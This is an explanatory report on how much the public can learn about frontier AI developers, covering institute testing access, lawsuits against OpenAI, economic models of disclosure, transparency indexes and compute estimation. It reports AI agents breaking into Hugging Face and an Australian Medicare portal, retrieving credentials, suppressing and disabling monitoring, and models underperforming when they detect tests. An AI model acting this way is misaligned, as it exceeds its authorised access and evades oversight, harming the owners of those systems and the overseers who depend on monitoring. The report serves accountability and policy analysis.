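The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) get most of their non-public access by agreement. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

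The companies later supplied more than the models. Both provided unreleased classifiers, and Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had also given the institutes versions of its models without safeguards, internal documents about how the safeguards worked, and the scores that its classifiers gave to particular inputs. The scores are especially useful because a tester can see how close a failed attempt came to defeating a classifier, not just that it failed, and adjust the next attempt.

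The way the institutes report this work determines how much of it the public can use. AISI's May 2024 update covered five models from major developers, identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It found that several answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Two could complete short tasks on their own, such as simple software engineering problems. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

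AISI withheld the names of the models and the chemistry and biology questions. There are good reasons to withhold the questions, because some could point readers towards dangerous knowledge, and developers could train future models on them, which would make later scores meaningless. For readers, the case for withholding the names is weaker. A legislator could learn from the update that safeguards across the industry were poor, but a hospital choosing between two of the models could not tell which was safer.

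The joint report on o1, published in December 2024, named the model and said that it had solved 45% of 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges in the American institute's tests, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Readers could link the result to a product and look up the challenges. The institutes cautioned that the scores may have understated what o1 could do because they had limited time and resources for testing.

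CAISI has disclosed more about some models that it could test without an agreement. In the autumn of 2025, it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model weights anyone can download. It reported that agents based on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material than agents based on the American frontier models it tested. CAISI did not need to preserve DeepSeek's cooperation, and the US government had a strategic interest in the comparison. An institute that relies on a developer for early access has more reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if nobody has asked it to leave anything out.

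### What investigators can compel

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions. Federal law exempts material obtained this way in an investigation from freedom-of-information requests, so the public usually learns what the agency found only if the agency sues, settles or issues a report.

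State attorneys general have investigated OpenAI over the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state sought information about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models more generally.

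On 16 November, California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 people or organisations that the state has not yet named.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is California's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California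 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

The caption does not cite SB 53, although a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute. Both laws it cites are much older and more general than SB 53, and neither depends on whether an event was a critical safety incident. This helps the state because most of the behaviour at issue may fall outside that definition.

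In the complaint, the California Attorney General says that OpenAI "recently admitted" to having lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest 80 similar attacks. The paragraph that gives the number does not define loss of control. Some cases may have been as serious as the Hugging Face attack, while others may have involved an agent that briefly reached a website it was supposed to avoid. The paragraph also omits the number of tests OpenAI ran,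 so nobody can calculate a rate or compare OpenAI with its competitors.

Even so, the number shows a gap in SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident under its own heading only if it causes death or bodily injury. Unless a case met another part of the definition, OpenAI did not have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Perhaps very few of the 80 would have appeared in the annual report, and any that did would have appeared without the company's name. OpenAI itself urged California in August to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

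Much of the rest of the complaint draws on information already public, including OpenAI's own disclosures. It describes agents that obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and others that got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's statement in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint collects these episodes in one document, but it is one side's accusation, and readers cannot inspect most of the records behind it.

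The state says it could not inspect many of them either. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. It also says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If this is true, a subpoena from the largest American state produced a count but few of the details needed to interpret it. A company can contest or negotiate a subpoena's scope, and a dissatisfied investigator may have to go to court.

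OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. He said that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI developer had identified. He listed for the Associated Press the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and its new framework for identifying such behaviour. He did not deny the figure of 80 in any of these statements.

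OpenAI's claim of openness has some support. On 16 September, it published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency even when unsure how significant an incident was. But Reuters notes that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The complaint also gives a reason why OpenAI might not always know about an incident in time. By its own account, the company learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A legal duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery does not help when the developer fails to detect them.

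California wants the court to order safer testing, take away any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The state can use the discovery process to seek the internal records it says OpenAI withheld. The public might then see some of them as evidence, although OpenAI can ask the judge to seal those that contain trade secrets or security details. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the state filed the suit.

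## Why does voluntary disclosure stop where it does?

OpenAI has published accounts of some incidents and, according to California's lawsuit, withheld the details of many others. Companies in many industries disclose selectively. Economists have modeled when companies volunteer information about themselves since the early 1980s, and their models explain a good deal of what frontier developers disclose and withhold.

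### Why silence should not last

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), concluded that almost every seller will disclose what it knows, even if no law requires it, under three conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, buyers must be able to verify it, and buyers must know that the seller has the information.

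Suppose many companies sell AI models whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers value each model at the quality they expect. If no company discloses its model's quality, buyers expect the average, 0.5, so any company with a model above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Buyers then know that the remaining models lie between 0 and 0.5, so they expect 0.25. Companies with models between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing too, which lowers the expectation to 0.125. This continues until only a company at the very bottom has no reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with buyers assuming the worst of any company that stays silent.

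Frontier developers stay silent about many things and still find plenty of customers, so at least one of the conditions must fail.

### Costs, unverifiable claims and unknown tests

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), assumed that disclosure has a cost, for example because competitors can use the information. Call this cost c. If every company below some threshold t stays silent, buyers value the silent companies at their average, t/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

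t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

Only companies with a quality above 2c disclose. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and buyers value every silent company at 0.2.

| Company's quality | Value after disclosing and paying the cost | Value if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Silent |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Silent |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Discloses |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Discloses |

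Unravelling still starts, but it stops before every company has disclosed. At first only companies above 0.7 disclose, then those above 0.55, then those above 0.475, and the threshold settles at 0.4. The company at 0.3 is better than buyers think, but proving it would cost more than the company would gain. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no company discloses, and buyers value them all at the average without marking any down for silence.

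Disclosure also fails if buyers cannot verify it. A company at 0.1 could then claim to be at 0.9, so buyers would ignore such claims and an honest company would gain nothing by making one. Many AI test results are nearly impossible for outsiders to verify. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies in their 2025 index published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them.

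In 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties non-profit, warned in comments on a draft report for California that a company's tests can be badly flawed even when it runs them in good faith. As an example, it cited Epoch AI's test of OpenAI's o3-mini model on a set of hard mathematics problems, which produced substantially different results from OpenAI's own.

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a company may stay silent even when disclosure is free and verifiable. Buyers may not know whether it has anything to disclose. Suppose that only half of the companies have tested their models, and that buyers cannot tell which. A silent company may have a bad result or no result. Companies with results disclose only those above a threshold t, which must equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

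t = (½ × ½ + ½ × t × t/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × t)

The solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so around two in five of the companies that ran the test hide the result, even though publishing it would cost them nothing. Hiding it works because some silent companies never ran the test, so buyers cannot assume the worst of everyone who is silent.

A rule requiring every developer to state which tests it had run would remove much of this protection. CDT expects that it would also make developers more reluctant to skip an important test, because they would have to admit it publicly.

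### Developers' reasons for secrecy

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is a single number. For frontier developers it has several sources, and each applies to different information.

Trade secrecy matters most for facts about training. The index team compiled Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* because Anthropic did not submit one. The report's first 18 questions all concern training data. On 11 of them, including those about the dataset's size, mix of languages and sources of licensed data, Anthropic says the information is proprietary and kept private to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

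This reason is a strong one, because finding out what works can account for much of the cost of building a model. IBM told the index team that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. It spent $4 million on data processing, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on later training and experiments. A competitor that knew IBM's choices could avoid some of the spending on data and settings. Frontier models cost far more, and a developer cannot make information secret again after publishing it.

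But, as with the training-data summaries, some of the facts that developers withhold would help a competitor very little. The index asks for a training dataset's size to only one significant figure, such as 3 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model processes). IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, both disclosed their training compute and stayed in the market, although they probably had less to lose than a frontier company. Trade secrecy is also a reason to keep information from competitors, which is different from keeping it from a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. Technical controls can also limit what a reviewer takes away.

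Anthropic also argued that naming its licensed data sources would not necessarily make its development more responsible. That may be true, but a publisher negotiating its own licence would still benefit from knowing who else had one.

Developers also worry that technical details will help people misuse a model. For example, explaining how a classifier decides which requests to block could help someone get past it. A company cannot control who reads a system card, and a single dangerous detail could do lasting damage.

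For the index, Wan and colleagues asked companies how they protect model weights from theft, and eight of the 13 disclosed enough to earn the point. Anthropic and Google were among them, even though both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers concluded that companies could give this level of detail with little or no loss of security. The same is probably true of dates and counts, such as how often a safeguard failed. Disclosing full test methods carries more risk. CDT wants developers to publish enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat their tests, but for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, that could mean publishing the dangerous questions. Someone would have to check such a test in confidence.

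User privacy is a strong reason not to release conversations. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing a name does not always hide who wrote a message. A developer that handed over its logs could break its promises to users and, in some places, the law.

But outsiders can learn a lot without reading the conversations. CDT argues that companies can share key information about how people use their models without compromising privacy, and Anthropic has published findings from one million consumer conversations. Companies can publish their total number of users or requests without revealing anything about any individual, yet Wan and colleagues found none that gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Amazon, Google, Meta and others were also vague about privacy itself, and did not disclose whether and how they remove a user's data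 from the training data when the user asks them to delete it.

The fear of lawsuits is harder to document because companies have little reason to announce it, so Wan and colleagues infer it from the companies' situation. Several developers face copyright suits over their training data, and Anthropic settled one, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A list of training sources could give the next claimant the evidence it needs. Publishing a risk assessment could also increase liability, since an injured customer could use it to show that the company knew about the danger. California's complaint against OpenAI relied heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. If disclosure attracts lawsuits, a company may even look less hard for problems.

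Still, a company that copies books unlawfully owes money because of the copying, and secrecy only shifts the loss to the authors. Lawmakers can make honest reporting less risky, as SB 53 does with its public-records exemption and its exception for reasonable errors made in good faith, but these protections do not stop a victim from suing over the harm itself.

These reasons make silence harder to interpret than in Verrecchia's model, where every company faces the same cost of disclosure. The company with the most valuable training method to protect may stay silent, but so may the company whose safety record would hurt it most in court, and a customer cannot tell them apart.

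A company's reasons not to disclose can also grow stronger over time, so a company that is open today may not remain so. CDT points out that a more capable model can earn more money, so delaying its release until the safety report is ready is more expensive. The model may also have more dangerous capabilities, which the company may not want to advertise. CDT cites a report that Google had already broken its 2023 commitment to publish a report with every significant new public release.

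### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows which subjects companies avoid and how they respond when asked, but not whether companies that withhold information have worse models. A company earns one point for each of the 100 indicators on which its disclosure is adequate. Stanford CRFM scored ten companies in the first edition, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same indicators.

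| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the team | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The last two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged. But some companies did become less open about specific facts. For example, AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but did not give a figure in 2025.

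Much of the rise in 2024 came from the request for reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed their training compute for the first time, while others explained how they enforce their usage policies or clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. In 2025, the team sent every company its provisional scores and invited a response. The average score then rose by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

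Some of these gains came from corrections and clarifications, so companies did not necessarily reveal a new fact for each point. Even so, the increases suggest that disclosure placed little burden on companies for many indicators. They had stayed silent partly because nobody had asked or because silence had no consequences.

But most of the companies that the team invited to submit a report in 2025 did not do so. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its own team was too busy. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

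The 2025 results also vary greatly by subject. The table shows the percentage of available points that companies earned.

| Subject | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| How the company acquired the data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Compute | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
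| Impact | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were more open than average about risks and safeguards, but disclosed almost nothing about data and compute. This fits the trade-secret explanation, and copyright suits give companies a second reason to disclose little about data. Fear of liability has not stopped these two companies from discussing risks. However, a company can earn most of the points for risks without revealing a serious failure. Companies scored best on usage policies and similar documents, which customers need and which can help a company defend itself in court.

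Wan and colleagues also found that developers tended to be most secretive about the models that Epoch AI estimated had used the most compute. One would expect this if developers have more to lose by disclosing information about models with greater commercial value.

A company's customers also appear to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as much on average as companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than a casual user to distrust a supplier that discloses little. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, but Amazon scored only 39, and one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses.

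Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers attribute most of the variation to company choice, since IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources used to build its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Choice clearly matters, but IBM's example doesn't show that OpenAI could be equally open without hurting its business more. IBM markets Granite as a model that businesses can trust, so publishing its methods may help sell it.

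### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The index covers facts that a company can plan to publish. Incidents are different, because outsiders may not know they happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice.

The model was an experimental one for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company had assigned it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions using published statistics. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into the Medicare portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal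 files and wrote some of its own.

In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from them.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
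| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and other central bodies have been told | 92 |

The public learned of the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email.

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. It discovered the breach while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, then did not tell the agency for another 29 days. Outsiders could not tell the two periods apart, as in Dye's model, where nobody can distinguish a company with bad news from one with no news. OpenAI faced no consequences for its silence until it disclosed the breach.

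Most of the usual reasons for secrecy do not explain the 29-day delay. A private email to the affected agency would have revealed no trade secrets or user conversations. Concern about misuse was a reason to tell the agency sooner, because the portal still had a vulnerability that someone else could have exploited. Fear of legal trouble is a more plausible explanation, though there is no public evidence that it caused the delay. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that, after the news broke, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government was considering "possible law-enforcement and legislative responses".

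OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This suggests a different problem, that OpenAI had waited to disclose until it understood more.

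OpenAI added to the delay by emailing an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay and that investigators would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

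OpenAI's account also changed. In an email on 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. On 28 September it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised and set out what it knew. IT-Online's summary of that statement lists credentials among the items the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the intervening 18 days. It has consistently said that it found no evidence that the model accessed individual medical records. Services Australia could examine its own server to check, but the public had to rely on what the company and the government said.

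Australia may soon depend less on developers' willingness to report breaches. TimesLIVE reports that companies there must already disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and new rules could place a similar duty on AI companies whose products break into other systems. If such a deadline had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 15 August, 26 days before it did. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches it had missed.

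## How much can be worked out from public information alone?

Nobody could have found out about the Medicare breach from public documents in the summer of 2026. Outsiders can work out some other non-public information. They can estimate training compute, at best to within a factor of three, because training a model takes a lot of hardware, and they can measure some capabilities directly because anyone can test a model once it is on sale. They usually learn about a safety failure only if the developer, a victim or an insider discloses it.

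### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out the group's two main methods, counting operations and working from the hardware.

For the first method, suppose that a language model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter every time it processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore needs roughly six operations per parameter per token:

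training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the data more than once, each pass counts. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those only the active parameters count.

The fictional model Heron has 900 billion parameters and took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If all its parameters are active, Larkspur must have trained it on about 74 trillion tokens. A developer that discloses any two of these figures therefore also reveals the third, at least approximately.

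The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. It has utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in its database.

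Suppose the press reports that Larkspur trained Heron for about three months on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so at 40% utilisation for 90 days an outsider would calculate:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

This is about 22% below the true figure. The outsider doesn't know the exact utilisation or training time, so it makes sense to try other values:

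| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate is a little over three times the lowest. All nine are above the 10²⁶ threshold, so the outsider could be fairly confident that SB 53 covers Heron. But a mistake about the number of chips could change that conclusion. If Larkspur used only 30,000 of the chips for Heron and the rest for other models, the middle estimate would drop to 9.3 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold.

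The format in which a chip stores numbers also affects estimates of training compute, since chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers reported training the small medical model on one chip for a week, but did not say which format they used. Epoch says the compute estimate could change by a factor of four depending on the format.

Epoch gives each entry in its database one of three confidence ratings, and each rating corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. The table shows the three intervals for the estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁶.

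| Rating | Typical basis | Margin either way | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Disclosed details, perhaps with an assumed utilisation | Factor of 3 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 9.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | Further details are ambiguous | Factor of 10 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for undisclosed details | Factor of 31 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 9.6 × 10²⁷ |

GPT-4 falls into the lowest category because Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. A margin that wide is good enough for a chart of growth over a decade, in which compute rises by many orders of magnitude. It is much less useful to a regulator, because the speculative range in the example runs from the European threshold to almost a hundred times the American one.

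Epoch's figure may also leave out compute that the law counts. SB 53 includes the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers increasingly improve models after their initial training. A model could therefore cross California's threshold during this later work while Epoch's main figure stayed below it.

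### Checking the estimates

Very few of these estimates can be checked against a developer's own figure. Epoch's documentation contains one such comparison, for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture used in most current language models. Epoch calculated from the published description of each layer that the model had about 210 million parameters, while the paper gives 213 million.

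The same example allows a rough comparison of two ways to count operations. Epoch added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The shortcut of six operations per parameter per token gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, about 40% more, which is a small error by Epoch's standards. The shortcut overcounts mainly because it includes parameters that are only used to look up words and need almost no arithmetic.

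But the paper described the architecture in full. The comparison confirms Epoch's arithmetic but is weak evidence for the accuracy of its guesses about a company that publishes nothing. A good test would need a closed frontier developer to disclose its compute after Epoch had estimated it, and such disclosures have become rarer. Outsiders could check an estimate for AI21 Labs' 2024 model, for example, but not for its 2025 one.

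When a developer discloses neither architecture nor hardware, Epoch can still estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that shows how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve matches the undisclosed model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier.

This works badly near the top of the curve. Take an invented benchmark where

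score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(x − 25)))

and x is the logarithm of compute to base 10. A rise in the score from 90% to 95% implies 2.4 times as much compute, while a rise from 95% to 99% implies 6.7 times as much. A couple of badly worded questions could shift the estimate severalfold.

Better training methods cause a different error, because they let a company reach the same score with less compute, which makes its model look as if it took more compute than it did. To limit this error for leading models of 2024, Epoch compared them only with models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also checks that the estimates stay about the same when it leaves out some of the scores, but every estimate could pass this check and still be too high.

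For many of the largest closed models of 2026, the inputs to the better methods are not public. Epoch cannot count operations for several models because the leading developers now withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. They also withhold the training duration, so Epoch needs a press report or a guess to use the hardware method. A model that only the developer's staff use may have no public benchmark scores either, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

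The content of the training data is harder still to estimate. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data prevented models from learning about biological threats. A safety researcher would therefore want to know what a developer had filtered out, but the compute formula gives only the number of tokens. Researchers can't realistically train a copy of the model to find out, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

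### Testing released models

Outsiders can measure a released model's capabilities directly. They can run it on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) and publish the score. They can also give every company's model the same tools and number of attempts, which developers generally don't do when they test their own models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) documents how much test conditions vary between developers. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic and Meta both tested their models on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Anthropic used 35 challenges and reported the success rate for single attempts, while Meta reported success within anywhere from one to 30 attempts. OpenAI used its own set of challenges and allowed 12 attempts.

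These choices can change a score dramatically. Heron broke into the simulated network in 7 of 20 attempts, or 35%. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 12 is:

1 − 0.65¹² ≈ 99%

Larkspur could truthfully publish either number. An independent tester who ran Heron and its competitors with one attempt each would give readers a fairer comparison. The tester could also check the company's own claim, as Epoch did when it tested o3-mini and got different results from OpenAI's.

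But a test of the public version may not reveal what the underlying model can do. If a model refuses to help with a dangerous task, the tester cannot easily tell whether it is able to. Developers avoid this problem by testing "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse. Meta tested such a version of its Muse Spark model and concluded that, without safeguards, the model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. An outsider with an ordinary account could test only the safeguarded version, and might have underestimated the model's capabilities.

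The public version may also be weaker than the models a company keeps for itself. While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce its hacking ability. Opus 4.7 scored far below Anthropic's Mythos on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Anyone who judged the company's most advanced work by Opus 4.7 would have underestimated it.

Even a carefully run benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. In experiments, some models have also performed worse when tested than in other settings. Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour during a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

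Some problems appear only in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Few independent researchers can obtain such data, because the companies hold most of the records of what people ask their chatbots.

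A benchmark also can't rank the leading models once they all pass it, though it can still identify a weak one. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of its Cybench challenges on single attempts, and Anthropic said that the latest frontier models had exhausted nearly all tests of this type.

### What the International AI Safety Report could draw on

For most risk data, outsiders have to collect what companies, victims, journalists and researchers have already made public. They can't run a benchmark or similar test to find out, for example, how often a company's monitoring failed last month.

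The International AI Safety Report does this on the largest scale. More than 30 writers produced the 2026 edition, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Specialists commented on early drafts. The nominees, senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then reviewed a combined draft. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented, but the writers had the final say.

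This process brings in expertise and a wide range of objections, but it doesn't include a right to inspect a developer's files. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers keep much of what they know about training data, safety problems and internal test results to themselves. Evidence about real-world use is also sparse in some areas. For example, Bengio and colleagues say that limited access to interaction data holds back independent research on whether chatbots and AI companions weaken people's ability to make their own decisions.

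Some of their evidence comes from the companies they are assessing. For example, they draw on security analyses by AI companies for the claim that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. The companies are well placed to see such attacks, but they choose which cases to publish, so the published cases can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Long reviews also go out of date quickly. The report was released in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. As an example of hacking ability, its summary cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Two months after the report's release, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. A legislator who relied on the report in May would have had outdated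 information. Some of the newer evidence may already have existed inside Anthropic when the report was finished.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

FLI publishes more often, about twice a year, and grades individual companies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six subjects. They used system cards, research papers, policies, benchmark results and press reports, and they say investigative journalism was important for learning about practices that companies had not disclosed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the subjects they knew, and FLI averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

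FLI warns that companies control what they disclose, so it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely publish this. It checked for dangerous-capability evaluations only in connection with public releases, because it knew too little about internal deployment. It also could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

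The first of these problems affects the low grades most. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai got an F for risk assessment, largely because the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. A company that ran excellent tests but didn't publish the results would probably get an F too. The grade is a fair mark for public accountability, but customers should not read it as a measure of how dangerous a company's model is.

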